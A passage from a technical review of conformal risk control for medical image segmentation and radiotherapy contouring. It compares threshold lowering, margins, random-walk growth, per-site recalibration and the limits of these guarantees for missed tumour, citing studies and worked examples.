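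4. At each threshold, work out every case's voxel false-negative rate (the share of its tumour that the mask leaves out) and average the rates to get R.
5. Keep the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{nR + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

Here α is the limit the clinic chooses, such as 0.10. The clinic then uses this one threshold for every new patient, and the expected share of tumour missed in a new patient is at most α.

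Suppose a clinic has 99 calibration cases and sets α to 10%:

| Threshold | Mean miss rate R | (99R + 1)/100 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 18.0% | 18.8% | no |
| 0.30 | 12.0% | 12.9% | no |
| 0.20 | 9.5% | 10.4% | no |
| 0.15 | 8.8% | 9.7% | yes |
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 6.0% | yes |

The clinic would choose 0.15 from these thresholds. A threshold of 0.20 fails even though its mean is below 10%, because with 99 cases the mean must be at most 9.1%. This limit falls with fewer cases, to 5.3% with 19 and zero with nine. With eight or fewer, no threshold can satisfy the rule, so the method marks the whole scan as tumour.

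Each patient with a tumour counts equally in R, whatever the tumour's size. R excludes patients without a tumour because the share of tumour missed is undefined for them, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

### Why the rule works

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new patient could swap places with any calibration case without changing the statistics. This assumption would fail if, for example, the calibration scans came from one type of scanner and the new patients' scans from another.

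If we knew the miss rates of all n + 1 patients at every threshold, including the new patient's, we could find the highest threshold at which their average is at most α. That threshold would be the same whichever patient was the new one. Since the new patient is equally likely to be any of them, the new patient's expected miss rate at that threshold is the group's average, which is at most α.

The new patient's miss rate is unknown, so the rule uses the worst case, 100%, which gives the 1 in nR + 1. This can raise the average but never lower it, so the chosen threshold is never higher than the ideal one. Since a lower threshold never increases the miss rate, the new patient's expected miss rate stays at or below α.

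Nothing in this argument requires a good network or calibrated probabilities. A poor network simply gets a low threshold and large masks.

The last step fails for measures that can get worse as the mask grows, such as precision or the Dice score. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example in which the rule leaves the expected loss close to its maximum, whatever limit the user sets. One remedy is to replace the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any lower one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) derives guarantees for such measures directly and applies them to the overlap of tumour masks and to the share of each mask that is healthy tissue.

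The rule is also only slightly stricter than necessary. Under mild conditions, the expected miss rate is at least α − 2/(n + 1), so with 99 cases and a limit of 10% it lies between 8% and 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of bowel polyps, using 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing. With a limit of 10%, the average miss rate over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%.

### Three kinds of guarantee

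Conformal risk control limits the average amount of missed tumour across possible calibration sets as well as future patients. A hospital that happens to collect easy calibration cases could therefore get a threshold that misses 13% of tumour on average, and keep using it for years. The guarantee would still hold, because other hospitals' thresholds would miss less.

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) guard against an unlucky calibration set in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. Their method requires an upper confidence bound on the average miss rate, rather than the observed average, to be below α. If the clinic accepts a probability δ of being unlucky, the simplest version of the condition is

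$$R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} < \alpha$$

With α and δ both at 10% and 1,000 cases, the observed mean must be below 6.6%, compared with 9.9% under conformal risk control. With 99 cases, no threshold qualifies. Bates and colleagues give this formula only as an illustration and recommend tighter bounds, but even those need more cases than conformal risk control does. Suppose a network misses the whole tumour in one patient in ten and nothing in the rest. The chance of seeing no missed tumour is 10.9% with 21 calibration cases and 9.8% with 22, so ruling out such a network with 90% confidence requires at least 22 cases.

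*Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of missing too much tumour in a single new case. The user sets a tolerance, such as missing 20% of the tumour, and α is now the acceptable probability of exceeding it. For each calibration case, the software finds the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate within the tolerance. It then sorts these thresholds from highest to lowest and takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases and α = 20%, this is the 80th, so at least 80 of the 99 calibration cases stay within the tolerance. If the new case's threshold were added to the list, it would be equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions, so the new case has at least an 80% chance of staying within the tolerance.

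| Method | What the limit applies to | Fewest calibration cases for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Expected miss rate, averaged over calibration sets and new patients | 9 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Average miss rate of future patients, with 90% confidence in the calibration set | 22 or 23, depending on the bound |
| Conformal Lesion Segmentation | Chance that a new case exceeds a set tolerance | 9 |

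At one point, Tan and colleagues describe their guarantee as a limit on the average miss rate, but their proof is about the miss rate of a single new case.

All three guarantees can hold even when some patients have a high miss rate. A network that misses the entire tumour in ten patients out of 100 and nothing in the other 90 meets all three limits at 10%. Luo and Zhou (2025) note in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* that earlier work has proved it impossible to guarantee coverage for every kind of patient without assumptions about the data.

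Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) measured how much the choice of guarantee affects individual cases in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*. They chose a separate threshold for each of 12 abdominal organs, using 25 calibration cases and a limit of 10%. Conformal risk control kept the average miss rate below 10%, but for the worst organ, 17.4% of cases had a miss rate above 10%. In the worst gallbladder and right kidney cases, the mask left out almost the whole organ.

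A variance-sensitive bound for risk-controlling prediction sets did much better, with at most 1.0% of cases having a miss rate above 10%. Its guarantee does not cover individual cases, though. The improvement came from lower thresholds, which enlarged the masks and brought the average miss rate down to about 1%. The methods were also compared on different sets of organs, because each method's results exclude any organ for which it could meet the limit only by marking everything.

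*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal risk control to limit the average loss among a chosen share of the worst cases. Limiting the average miss rate to 10% among the worst tenth of patients would take at least 99 calibration cases, compared with nine for the same limit across all patients, and the whole tumour could still be missed in one patient in 100. Yeh and colleagues tested the extension on the finances of battery storage, not on tumours.

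All these limits apply to missed voxels. Our patient's mask misses 1.6% of the tumour volume, which is well within the 10% limit, even though it leaves out the node. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) reports that a study of PET/CT scans found that a single threshold can certify a limit on missed voxels but not on entirely missed lesions.

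### The cost of lowering the threshold

A conformal result means little without the amount of healthy tissue the mask takes in.

Tan and colleagues tested their method on six collections of CT lesions with five networks. On kidney tumours, the networks missed between 49% and 58% of the tumour on average at the usual threshold of 0.5. With a tolerance of 20% and a 20% chance of exceeding it, the calibrated thresholds reduced this to between 9% and 11%. But the networks performed very poorly before calibration, and a network that already finds most of the tumour would have less to gain.

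It is hard to judge how much non-tumour tissue the enlarged masks include. Tan and colleagues plot how much of the scan the masks fill at different settings, but they do not report precision or Dice scores for them.

It is also unclear how well their results apply to a new patient. In each collection, the number of training samples is three quarters of the number of lesions, which suggests that each "case" was a lesion rather than a patient. The liver collection has 832 lesions from 113 scans, so lesions from the same patient were probably in both the calibration and test sets.

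Adhikary and colleagues measured how much healthy tissue the masks included. With 25 cases, the variance-sensitive bound gave usable masks for six organs, including the liver and spleen, with a precision between 0.62 and 0.90. An older bound with the same guarantee gave a precision of 0.39 for the liver and no more than 0.01 for the other five. For the liver, the older bound added 21 healthy voxels for every liver voxel, compared with 0.16 for the variance-sensitive bound. Both bounds were tested with the same network and cases, so the difference came entirely from the statistics.

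For the other six organs, neither bound gave a precision of 0.5 with 25 cases. For the gallbladder, duodenum and adrenal glands, 100 cases were still not enough. The researchers could always obtain a guarantee for these organs, but only with masks that lay mostly outside the organ.

### Adding a margin instead

In *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets*, Mossina and Friedrich (2025) widen the mask evenly on all sides, whereas lowering the threshold can add voxels anywhere in the scan. For each calibration image, they count how many one-pixel steps the mask has to grow to cover a set share of the true region. They then widen every new mask by a number of steps that is enough for about 90% of the calibration images. This gives the same kind of guarantee as Tan and colleagues' method, with at least a 90% probability that the widened mask covers the set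 share in a new image.

The result resembles the margin around a clinical target, except that its width is based on the software's measured errors. The method requires only the finished mask, so a hospital could use it with commercial software that does not show its probabilities.

Mossina and Friedrich compared the two approaches on polyps. The table gives the average area of the enlarged mask as a multiple of the original.

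| Share of the polyp to cover in 90% of images | Lower threshold | Even margin |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 99% | 8.95 | 1.78 |
| 99.9% | 15.0 | 2.03 |

At 90%, lowering the threshold and adding a margin around the mask include about the same amount of background. At 99%, the threshold method includes a great deal of it. An overconfident network gives the last few polyp pixels a probability close to zero, as it does most of the background, so a threshold low enough to include those pixels also includes specks of background all over the image. The missing pixels usually lie next to the mask, where a margin can cover them while adding little background.

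A stricter target also requires a larger mask. When the target rose from covering 90% of the polyp in 90% of images to covering 90% of it in 95% of images, both methods needed a mask about three times the original area. The increase would be larger in three dimensions, because a proportional margin that enlarges a circle to 1.78 times its area enlarges a sphere to 2.4 times its volume.

Adding a margin works poorly when the missed tumour lies far from the mask, as Mossina and Friedrich acknowledge. If our patient's tongue tumour and node are spheres with centres 5 cm apart, the margin would have to be 36 mm wide to cover the whole node, and the mask would grow from 30 ml to almost 700 ml. If the original mask is empty, a margin cannot be added at all.

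### Letting the image guide the growth

Neither approach uses the appearance of the surrounding tissue. A doctor extending an outline would follow the organ and stop at its edge. Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert (2026) try to imitate this behaviour in *Anatomically-Aware Conformal Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Random Walks*.

They first run the scan through DINOv3, a large network that describes each pixel by a long list of numbers. Pixels with similar surroundings and texture get similar lists. The software links each pixel to the 20 others most like it, then replaces its tumour or organ probability s with a weighted average of theirs:

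$$s_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = e^{-\beta d_{ij}}$$

The term d is the difference between two pixels' descriptions, and β controls how quickly one pixel's influence on another falls as d increases. After ten rounds, the probability has risen for pixels that the network had scored low but that look like the rest of the organ, and fallen for isolated false spots. The software then applies conformal risk control to the new probabilities.

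Gaillochet and colleagues compared the three ways of growing a mask, using a limit of 10%. The table shows the size of each grown mask as a multiple of the original, with the average share of the organ it covered in brackets.

| Structure | Lower threshold | Even margin | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle, MRI | 1.88 (96%) | 1.83 (97%) | 1.36 (96%) |
| Right ventricle, MRI | 2.39 (96%) | 2.64 (98%) | 1.35 (96%) |
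| Heart, ultrasound | 1.39 (95%) | 1.74 (98%) | 1.23 (95%) |
| Pancreas, CT | 50.6 (94%) | 17.4 (98%) | 4.3 (92%) |

The random walk gave the smallest masks in all four tests. For the pancreas, its Dice score after enlargement was 0.50, compared with 0.12 for the lower threshold and 0.25 for the margin. Before enlargement, the Dice score was 0.64, but the mask covered only 58% of the organ. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the margin method, which covered more of each organ than the limit required.

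Much of the healthy tissue included in the masks in every column is due to the small calibration set. With 20 images and a limit of 10%, the rule allows a mean miss rate of 5.5% on those images. With a limit of 5% it allows 0.25%, and the ordinary threshold then made the pancreas masks 140 times their original size. On the ultrasound scans, the random-walk masks covered 99% of the heart with ten calibration images, 95% with 20 and 92% with 100. The Dice score rose from 0.80 with 20 images to 0.83 with 100. Labelling more cases may therefore spare as much healthy tissue as improving the method.

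Gaillochet and colleagues chose the settings of the random walk by maximising the Dice score on the calibration images. Strictly, the guarantee then no longer applies, because the method has been adapted to those images and not to the new ones. Mossina and Friedrich warn against using calibration data to choose the shape of their margin for the same reason. Gaillochet and colleagues also tested the walk on single slices of organs that every patient has, so their results do not show whether it would spread into a lobe of a tumour that the segmentation had missed.

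### Spreading the misses more evenly

When every image gets the same threshold, high coverage on easy images can offset very low coverage on others. Luo and Zhou measured this on 798 polyp images. With the limit on missed polyp set at 10%, ordinary conformal risk control covered an average of 90.0% of the polyp, as it should. But the standard deviation across images was 25 percentage points, and coverage was on average 16 points above or below the 90% target.

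Their method, Conformal Risk Adaptation, gives each image its own threshold. The software adds up the probabilities of all the pixels, then includes pixels in the mask, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities reach a set share of the total. If the total is 1,000 and the share is 95%, it stops when the probabilities of the included pixels add up to 950. The calibration cases determine this share instead of the threshold. In a faint image where no pixel has a probability above 0.3, a fixed threshold of 0.4 would leave the mask empty, but this method would still mark the most suspicious pixels.

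| Method, with a limit of 10% | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Average distance from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 90.0% | 25 points | 16 points |
| Share of total probability | 90.1% | 21 points | 14 points |
| The same, with recalibrated probabilities | 90.1% | 16 points | 11 points |
| The same, with images in groups | 90.8% | 16 points | 10 points |

Most of the improvement came from recalibrating the probabilities on another set of labelled images. Recalibration matters more here than in ordinary conformal risk control because the method depends on the sum of the probabilities as well as their order. For the last row, the researchers also grouped images by total probability and calibrated each group separately.

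Luo and Zhou do not report how much healthy tissue the masks included. If the network's predictions are uncertain throughout an image, the probability is spread thinly over a wide area, so a mask containing 95% of it could be very large.

### Training the network for the limit

The methods described so far leave the network unchanged. Yeh and colleagues instead retrain it to produce fewer false positives once the limit is in place. During training, they split each batch of images in half. They use the first half to set a threshold by the conformal rule and the second to measure how much healthy tissue the masks include at that threshold. They then adjust the network to reduce that amount.

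This works because the conformal threshold equals the probability the network assigns to one tumour pixel, the one whose removal from the mask would push the miss rate over the limit. Raising that pixel's probability raises the threshold, which removes healthy pixels from every mask. Ordinary training gives that pixel no special importance. After training, the researchers recalibrate the network on fresh cases so that the guarantee remains valid.

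On polyp images, this reduced the false-positive rate (the share of healthy pixels wrongly marked) by an average of 23% to 42% when the miss rate was limited to 1%, 5% or 10%. All the networks stayed within these limits. Ordinary fine-tuning before calibration did not reduce the false-positive rate as much.

With a limit of 1%, however, the ordinary methods marked up to 80% of the healthy pixels as polyp. Reducing that figure by 42% would still leave 46% of the healthy pixels inside the mask, far too many for a radiotherapy target. Nobody appears to have tested conformal risk training on three-dimensional tumours.

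### Prediction sets in breast radiotherapy

Borden, Graham-Knight and colleagues (2026) applied conformal prediction to breast radiotherapy in *Uncertainty quantification of U-Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction*. Their network outlined the heart and lungs on CT scans from cancer centres in British Columbia. They gave each pixel a set of plausible labels instead of enlarging a mask. The software adds labels to the set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a calibrated cut-off. If a pixel is 70% likely to be heart and 25% likely to be background, a cut-off of 90% puts both labels in its set, and the map shows the pixel as uncertain.

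The uncertain pixels lay mainly along borders, as in other uncertainty maps. The network also drew a heart in 3,409 slices where the reference had none, 29% of the slices in which both lungs were outlined. The new finding was that these false hearts shrank faster than real ones as the researchers demanded more confidence, which gives a way to recognise structures that should not be there. A cut-off based on this difference would have removed 136 of 237 false hearts in one comparison, but also 94 of 944 real ones. Some of the "false" hearts may have been real, since clinicians did not always outline the heart and their habits changed between 2001 and 2019.

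This is useful for checking software before a hospital adopts it, but it does not limit missed tumour. The study included no tumours, and removing uncertain pixels makes a mask smaller. A target of 90% correct pixels is also easy to reach when most of the scan is background.

A further weakness of the calibration is that Borden and colleagues pooled about 630 million pixels from 2,407 slices and treated each pixel as a separate calibration case. The pixels came from at most 138 scans, and neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together. Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) explain in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction* that this invalidates the usual guarantee because individual voxels are not exchangeable, even if patients are. Each patient should therefore contribute a single number to the calibration.

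### Limits on a predicted dose

Brodeur and colleagues applied this principle to software that uses the scan and the outlines to predict the dose a good treatment plan would deliver. They calibrated on 50 head and neck patients, tested on another 50, and repeated this with 25 random splits. In one version, each patient's number was the largest error at any voxel. The resulting intervals contained the true dose at every voxel in about 90% of patients, but the median interval inside the target was 45.5 Gy, which is too wide to be useful for a prescription of 70 Gy.

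When the researchers calibrated the target separately and required the intervals to be right for only 90% of its voxels, the median width fell to 8.6 Gy. Widening the intervals where an ensemble of 16 networks disagreed and narrowing them elsewhere reduced it to 8.1 Gy. The remaining 10% of voxels could still include a cold spot large enough to sharply lower the chance of tumour control. The software also assumes the outlines are correct, so its intervals do not account for tumour outside them.

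## When conformal limits fail: entirely missed lesions and new hospitals

A patient can be left with an untreated lesion even when a conformal limit on missed tumour holds exactly. The limit can also stop holding when a hospital's scans differ from the calibration cases. Researchers have proposed fixes for both problems, but these usually involve marking or checking more healthy tissue.

### Lesions that no usable threshold recovers

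Lowering the threshold helps to find a lesion only if the network gave it a higher probability than most healthy tissue. In *What Can Conformal Risk Control Certify for PET/CT Tumour Segmentation?*, Zheng and Ray (2026) applied LesionTracer, the competition winner described earlier, to 900 autoPET cases and looked for a single threshold that would satisfy a limit on missed tumour. They measured missed tumour in two ways, by the share of tumour voxels missed and by whether the mask missed a lesion at all. For each measure, the average had to be at most 10%, with 90% confidence in the calibration set.

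No threshold that Zheng and Ray tried met the limit on missed lesions. Even at the lowest threshold, the rate of missed lesions was 17.7% among calibration cases with tumours. They could not meet the limit whether they required the mask to cover 50% or 90% of a lesion. A threshold of zero would meet it, but only by marking the whole scan as tumour. They conclude that a single threshold cannot recover lesions "the network never supported".

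The limit on missed voxels was achievable only when tumour-free cases counted as having a miss rate of zero, which makes it much weaker for patients who have tumours. Kataria and colleagues found visible tumours in 489 of 900 patients from the same collection. With that mix, an average miss rate of 10% across all patients allows an average of 18% among those with tumours. The 17.7% for missed lesions, by contrast, excludes tumour-free cases. Including them would lower it to about 9.6%, but the limit on missed lesions would probably still fail once the calculation added a margin for chance.

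### Why a limit on missed nodules can work

A limit on missed lesions is easier to meet when a radiologist can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds. Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024) calibrated software that looks for lung nodules on CT scans in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*. Its network covers the scan with a dense grid of boxes and scores how confident it is that each box contains a nodule. Radiologists see only the boxes that score above a threshold. The researchers used conformal risk control to choose this threshold, so that the software would miss on average at most 10% of the nodules in a scan.

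The software found 91.35% of the nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, with an average of 2.25 false boxes per scan. Systems in clinical use typically produce between one and four false boxes.

Several differences explain why this worked when the PET limit did not. Hulsman and colleagues limited the share of nodules missed, so missing one nodule out of ten counts as 10%, whereas an all-or-nothing loss would count it the same as missing all ten. Nodules that three radiologists agree on are also likely to be easier to find. Finally, a box only has to point to the right place, and a radiologist can dismiss a false one, whereas a treatment plan would deliver a high dose to every false region in a tumour mask.

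The result depends heavily on what counts as a nodule. For nodules that only one radiologist had marked, the software needed far too many boxes to reach the same limit. A hospital that treats every doubtful spot as a nodule would therefore get a much longer list to check than one that requires radiologists to agree.

Hulsman and colleagues also average the miss rate over scans instead of pooling all the nodules. Suppose one patient has 20 nodules and ten others have one each. Software that finds only the first patient's 20 nodules has found 67% of all nodules, but it has missed the only nodule in ten of the 11 patients. Averaged over scans, its sensitivity is only 9%. The usual way of evaluating nodule detectors pools the nodules and can hide such failures.

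### When widening the mask stops too soon

The conformal margins described earlier grow the mask one voxel at a time. To reach a focus the network missed on the other side of the brain, the mask would have to grow across most of the brain, so researchers cap the number of steps. Vargas, Rossi and Zuluaga (2026) showed in *Beyond Morphological Dilation* that this cap can make the guarantee meaningless.

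They studied 1,239 patients from BraTS 2021, a public collection of brain tumour MRI scans. A network outlined three regions: the whole tumour, including the swelling around it; the tumour core, without the swelling; and the enhancing tumour, the part that brightens after an injection of contrast agent. The network entirely missed at least one separate focus of the whole tumour in 10% of patients, of the core in 32%, and of the enhancing tumour in 46%. These figures exclude foci smaller than 0.1 ml, about 6 mm across, because the reference labels are unreliable at that size.

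Vargas and colleagues stopped counting at 20 steps and recorded a score of 20 for any mask that would have needed more. With 99 calibration patients and a target of 90%, the software widens every new mask by the 90th-lowest score. If 16 patients reached the cap, the 84th to 99th scores are all 20, so the software widens every new mask by 20 steps. No new patient can have a recorded score above 20, so the method formally succeeds every time, even though a patient whose mask needed 35 steps still has tumour outside it.

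The table shows the results for a target of 90%.

| Region | Patients at the cap | Formal coverage | Widened masks that contained the full tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 15.7% | 100% | 84.2% |
| Tumour core | 9.1% | 90.6% | 90.5% |
| Enhancing tumour | 9.8% | 93.5% | 89.9% |

The conformal proof still holds for the whole tumour, but it applies to the capped score rather than to the tumour itself. For the enhancing tumour, the share of patients at the cap was so close to 10% that the result depended on how patients were randomly divided into calibration and test groups. The guarantee was empty in 43 of the 100 divisions.

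The network missed a focus of the tumour core in 32% of patients, but only 9.1% reached the cap, so most of the missed foci must have been close enough to the mask for a 20 mm margin to cover. For the whole tumour, more patients reached the cap than had a missed focus. In those who reached it without a missed focus, the network had left out tissue more than 20 steps from the mask.

### Bounding the missed volume without locating it

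Vargas and colleagues propose a certificate in two parts, which treats missed foci separately from badly drawn edges. The software first divides the reference tumour in each calibration case into separate foci, and counts a focus as found if the mask overlaps it by at least one voxel. It then calculates two numbers for each case:

- the number of steps the mask has to grow to cover the foci it found
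- the share of the total tumour volume that lies in foci it missed

The software calibrates each number so that a new patient's value has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. The chance that either number is exceeded is then at most 10%, so with at least 90% probability, the widened mask covers every focus the network found and the missed foci make up no more than a stated share of the tumour.

That share was 0.64% for the whole tumour, 0.43% for the core and 1.72% for the enhancing tumour. Shares this small can still matter, since 0.64% of a 100 ml tumour is a focus about 11 mm across. Our patient's missed node makes up 1.6% of the tumour volume, so a mask that omitted it would satisfy a limit of 1.72%.

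The certificate also does not show whether a particular patient has a missed focus, or where it is. A clinician would know that some tumour may lie outside the mask, but would still have to search the whole scan for it. The certificate's advantage over the capped margin is that it makes the possible omission explicit.

For the whole tumour, even with the missed foci handled separately, both parts of the certificate held in only 85.3% of patients, because the cap still affected foci that the network had found but outlined badly. The researchers therefore replaced the even margin with one that grows faster where the tumour probability is higher. Its speed at each voxel is the tumour probability plus 0.05, so it advances about 21 times as fast through confidently marked tumour as through apparently healthy tissue. Because the speed is never zero, the margin eventually reaches every focus and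 needs no cap. With this guided margin, both parts of the certificate held in 91.1% of patients.

These guarantees require very large masks. The paper gives mask volumes in voxels, but the figures fit the size of a BraTS scan (8.9 million voxels) only if they are in thousands of voxels, which makes each unit 1 ml.

| Method, whole tumour | Guarantee held when covering all of it | Mask volume | Mask volume when covering 95% of it |
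|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 90.0% | 8,910 ml | 2,489 ml |
| Even margin | 84.2% | 426 ml | 135 ml |
| Guided margin | 90.0% | 497 ml | 118 ml |
| Two-part, even margin | 85.3% | 426 ml | 160 ml |
| Two-part, guided margin | 91.1% | 524 ml | 138 ml |

Lowering the threshold marks almost the entire scan. A mask of about 500 ml, more than a third of a typical brain, is also far too large to treat. When the mask has to cover only 95% of the tumour, it shrinks to between 118 and 160 ml for every method except the lower threshold, and all of them meet the 90% target. One reason is that a small missed focus can fall within the 5% that the mask may leave out, so it no longer counts as a failure even though it is still untreated.

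The network was itself trained on BraTS 2021, and the paper does not state whether any of the 1,239 patients were in the training set. If some were, the network would probably miss more foci in new patients, and limits based on these cases would be too optimistic.

### Errors away from the contour

Software can also meet a limit on total errors mainly by catching the easy ones. Suppose a mask has 1,000 wrongly labelled pixels, 800 near its contour and 200 elsewhere. Software that flags all 800 and none of the 200 leaves 20% of the errors unflagged, so it meets a limit of 20%. But a clinician who checked the contour would have found those 800 anyway, and the other 200 could be a missed lobe of the tumour.

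*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* measured this effect on photographs of skin lesions and breast ultrasound images. It left the masks unchanged and trained a second network to predict which pixels were mislabelled. Conformal risk control then set how many pixels to flag for review, with a limit of 20% on the average share of errors left unflagged. The study compared a pooled limit on all errors with separate regional limits for errors within five pixels of the contour and errors elsewhere.

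| | Skin, pooled | Skin, regional | Ultrasound, pooled | Ultrasound, regional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors near the contour left unflagged | 13.7% | 18.8% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Errors elsewhere left unflagged | 31.8% | 19.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Share of the image flagged | 9.8% | 11.4% | 15.1% | 20.0% |
| Patches of missed lesion flagged | 72% | 82% | 61% | 76% |

With pooled limits, the software flagged more contour errors than it had to and left about a third of the others unflagged. Regional limits evened this out. The ultrasound result of 20.9% is slightly above the limit, but the average was 19.3% when the researchers divided the images 500 different ways.

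In the last row of the table, a patch of missed lesion counts as flagged if the software flagged at least a tenth of it. If the software had to flag at least half, regional limits would flag only 54% of the patches on skin and 47% on ultrasound, compared with 41% and 32% for the pooled limits.

The flagged area grew by only a few percentage points on average, but the increase was concentrated in a minority of images. In 5% of ultrasound images, the software flagged at least 38.5% of the image. Tightening the limit from 20% to 10% also increased the average flagged area, from 11.4% to 18.9% for skin images and from 20.0% to 30.9% for ultrasound.

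Flagging more pixels does not by itself solve the problem. When the researchers ignored the regions and flagged the most suspicious pixels, using the same area in each image as the regional method, they still missed 28% of the errors away from the contour on skin images and 26% on ultrasound. The second network also made a large difference. With a tenth of each skin image flagged, it caught 53% of these errors, compared with 21% for entropy, which is highest along the contour.

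Regional limits fail when the second network also misses the lesion. In one ultrasound image, the segmentation network missed a small lesion and produced an empty mask. The second network gave the lesion only a slightly raised risk of error, so the pooled method flagged none of it and the regional method flagged only part. Covering the whole lesion would have required flagging much of the image.

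The study used two-dimensional images with one kind of structure to outline, so it does not show how much of a three-dimensional scan a clinician would have to check. The ultrasound collection has no patient identifiers, so images of the same patient may have been in both the calibration and test sets, which would make the results look more reliable than they are.

### Using a threshold at another hospital

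All these limits assume that new patients resemble the calibration cases. Adhikary and colleagues tested what happens when they do not. They calibrated thresholds for 12 abdominal organs to limit missed voxels to 10%, using 236 CT scans from AMOS, a public research collection. They applied the same thresholds to RAOS, a set of 163 cancer patients at another site, many of whom had had an organ partly or completely removed.

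| Organ | Missed on the calibration scans | Missed at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Duodenum | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| Gallbladder | 6.3% | 16.1% |
| Oesophagus | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| Pancreas | 6.3% | 15.2% |
| Right kidney | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| Left kidney | 6.4% | 13.0% |
| Spleen | 6.4% | 10.5% |
| Bladder | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Liver | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| Stomach | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| Adrenal glands | 0% | 0% |

Seven of the 12 organs exceeded the limit, although the spleen did so only narrowly. The two adrenal glands stayed within it because their threshold was zero, so the masks marked everything. At the new site, the network gave an average of 30% of the duodenum a probability below the organ's threshold of only 0.024.

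Surgery does not seem to be the main cause. The average miss rate across organs was 11.1% in patients with no organ removed and 12.2% in those with a whole organ removed. Scanners or imaging settings may have differed, but the collections do not include enough detail to check.

A smaller calibration set made the thresholds appear to transfer better. With 59 AMOS cases instead of 236, typically only two organs exceeded the 10% limit, and the number exceeding a 5% limit fell from six to zero. This happened because smaller calibration sets lead to lower thresholds. At the 5% limit, eight of the 12 thresholds were so low that the masks marked everything, so a hospital cannot judge a transferred threshold by its miss rate alone.

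The same problem affects tumours. Shahid (2026), in *When Calibration Fails the Vulnerable Hospital*, examined scans of 1,251 brain tumour patients from 20 institutions. A single threshold calibrated on the pooled data met the limit on average but exceeded it at 40% of the institutions, by 7.8 percentage points at the worst one. Some of these failures could be due to chance at institutions with few patients. Shahid proposes using shrinkage, a statistical technique that generally combines a small group's data with the pooled data, so that a hospital with few cases does not have to rely on those cases alone.

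When a mask's conformal limit no longer holds, the mask shows no sign of it. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) reports such failures in outlines of blood vessels in the eye, using three public databases with different cameras and populations.

### How many local cases a hospital needs

One possible fix is to give more weight to calibration patients whose scans resemble the new hospital's. Adhikary and colleagues point out that this corrects only for differences in the scans. It cannot correct for differences in how the new hospital's doctors would outline the same scan, for example because they follow another guideline.

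The researchers therefore recalibrated the thresholds on labelled cases from the new site. They considered a threshold usable if it met the limit on other patients from that site and at least half of the mask was really the organ. Hospitals that give radiotherapy may already have outlines of these organs from earlier treatments that are suitable for this recalibration.

With the variance-sensitive bound described earlier, 25 local cases were enough for the liver, spleen, stomach, bladder and both kidneys. The pancreas needed about 40 and the oesophagus about 80, while even 100 were not enough for the other four organs.

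The table compares the rules for the six easier organs. Its last three columns show how much of an organ the masks missed after calibration on 25 local cases with a 10% limit. Each figure is the worst result among the organs for which the rule found a threshold above zero.

| Rule | Cases for a 10% limit | Cases for a 5% limit | Mean miss rate | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
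| Conformal risk control | 10–15 | 25 | 6.6% | 92.2% | 100% |
| Variance-sensitive bound | 25 | 50–80 | 1.2% | 9.2% | 64% |
| Older bound | 30–40 | 60–100 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 29% |

Conformal risk control needs the fewest cases, but some of its masks are much worse than the average suggests. For one organ, one mask in 100 missed at least 92% of the organ, although no organ's mean miss rate was above 6.6%. The older bound looks safest partly because its results cover only two organs.

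Each limit also applies to only one organ. If a hospital wants 90% confidence that all 12 limits hold at once, the variance-sensitive bound needs 50 to 60 cases instead of 25 for the six easier organs.

These numbers may be too low for other hospitals, because all the recalibration cases came from one site. They also apply to organs that the researchers knew were present. No study appears to have established how many local cases a hospital needs to recalibrate for tumours in three-dimensional scans.

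The skin lesion results offer a rough comparison. When the triage study applied its thresholds to a different collection of skin photographs, the regional method left 26% of the errors away from the contour unflagged, above its limit of 20%. Recalibrating on 100 images from the new collection reduced that share to an average of 19.3% and increased the flagged area from 13.9% to 16.2%. The unflagged share on the test images still exceeded the limit in 41% of the random splits, as can happen when a guarantee covers only the average.

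A hospital would also have to recalibrate after a software update that changes the segmentation network. The new version makes different errors, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold, even if the new version is more accurate.

Small local sets are also unlikely to reveal rare misses. Suppose 3% of a hospital's patients have an unusual tumour that the network misses entirely. A random set of 25 patients has a 47% chance of containing none of them. If it contains one, that patient adds four percentage points to the mean miss rate. Conformal risk control with a 10% limit allows a mean miss rate of up to 6.4% in a set of that size, so the threshold could stay the same.

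## How clinicians use uncertainty when they review contours

Before a hospital uses an automatic contour, a clinician scrolls through the scan slice by slice, corrects the contour where it looks wrong and approves it. Showing the software's uncertainty could make this review faster and safer. Researchers have timed clinicians at this task and measured how closely they agree, but no study appears to have tested whether an uncertainty display helps them find tumour that the software left out.

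### What appears on the screen

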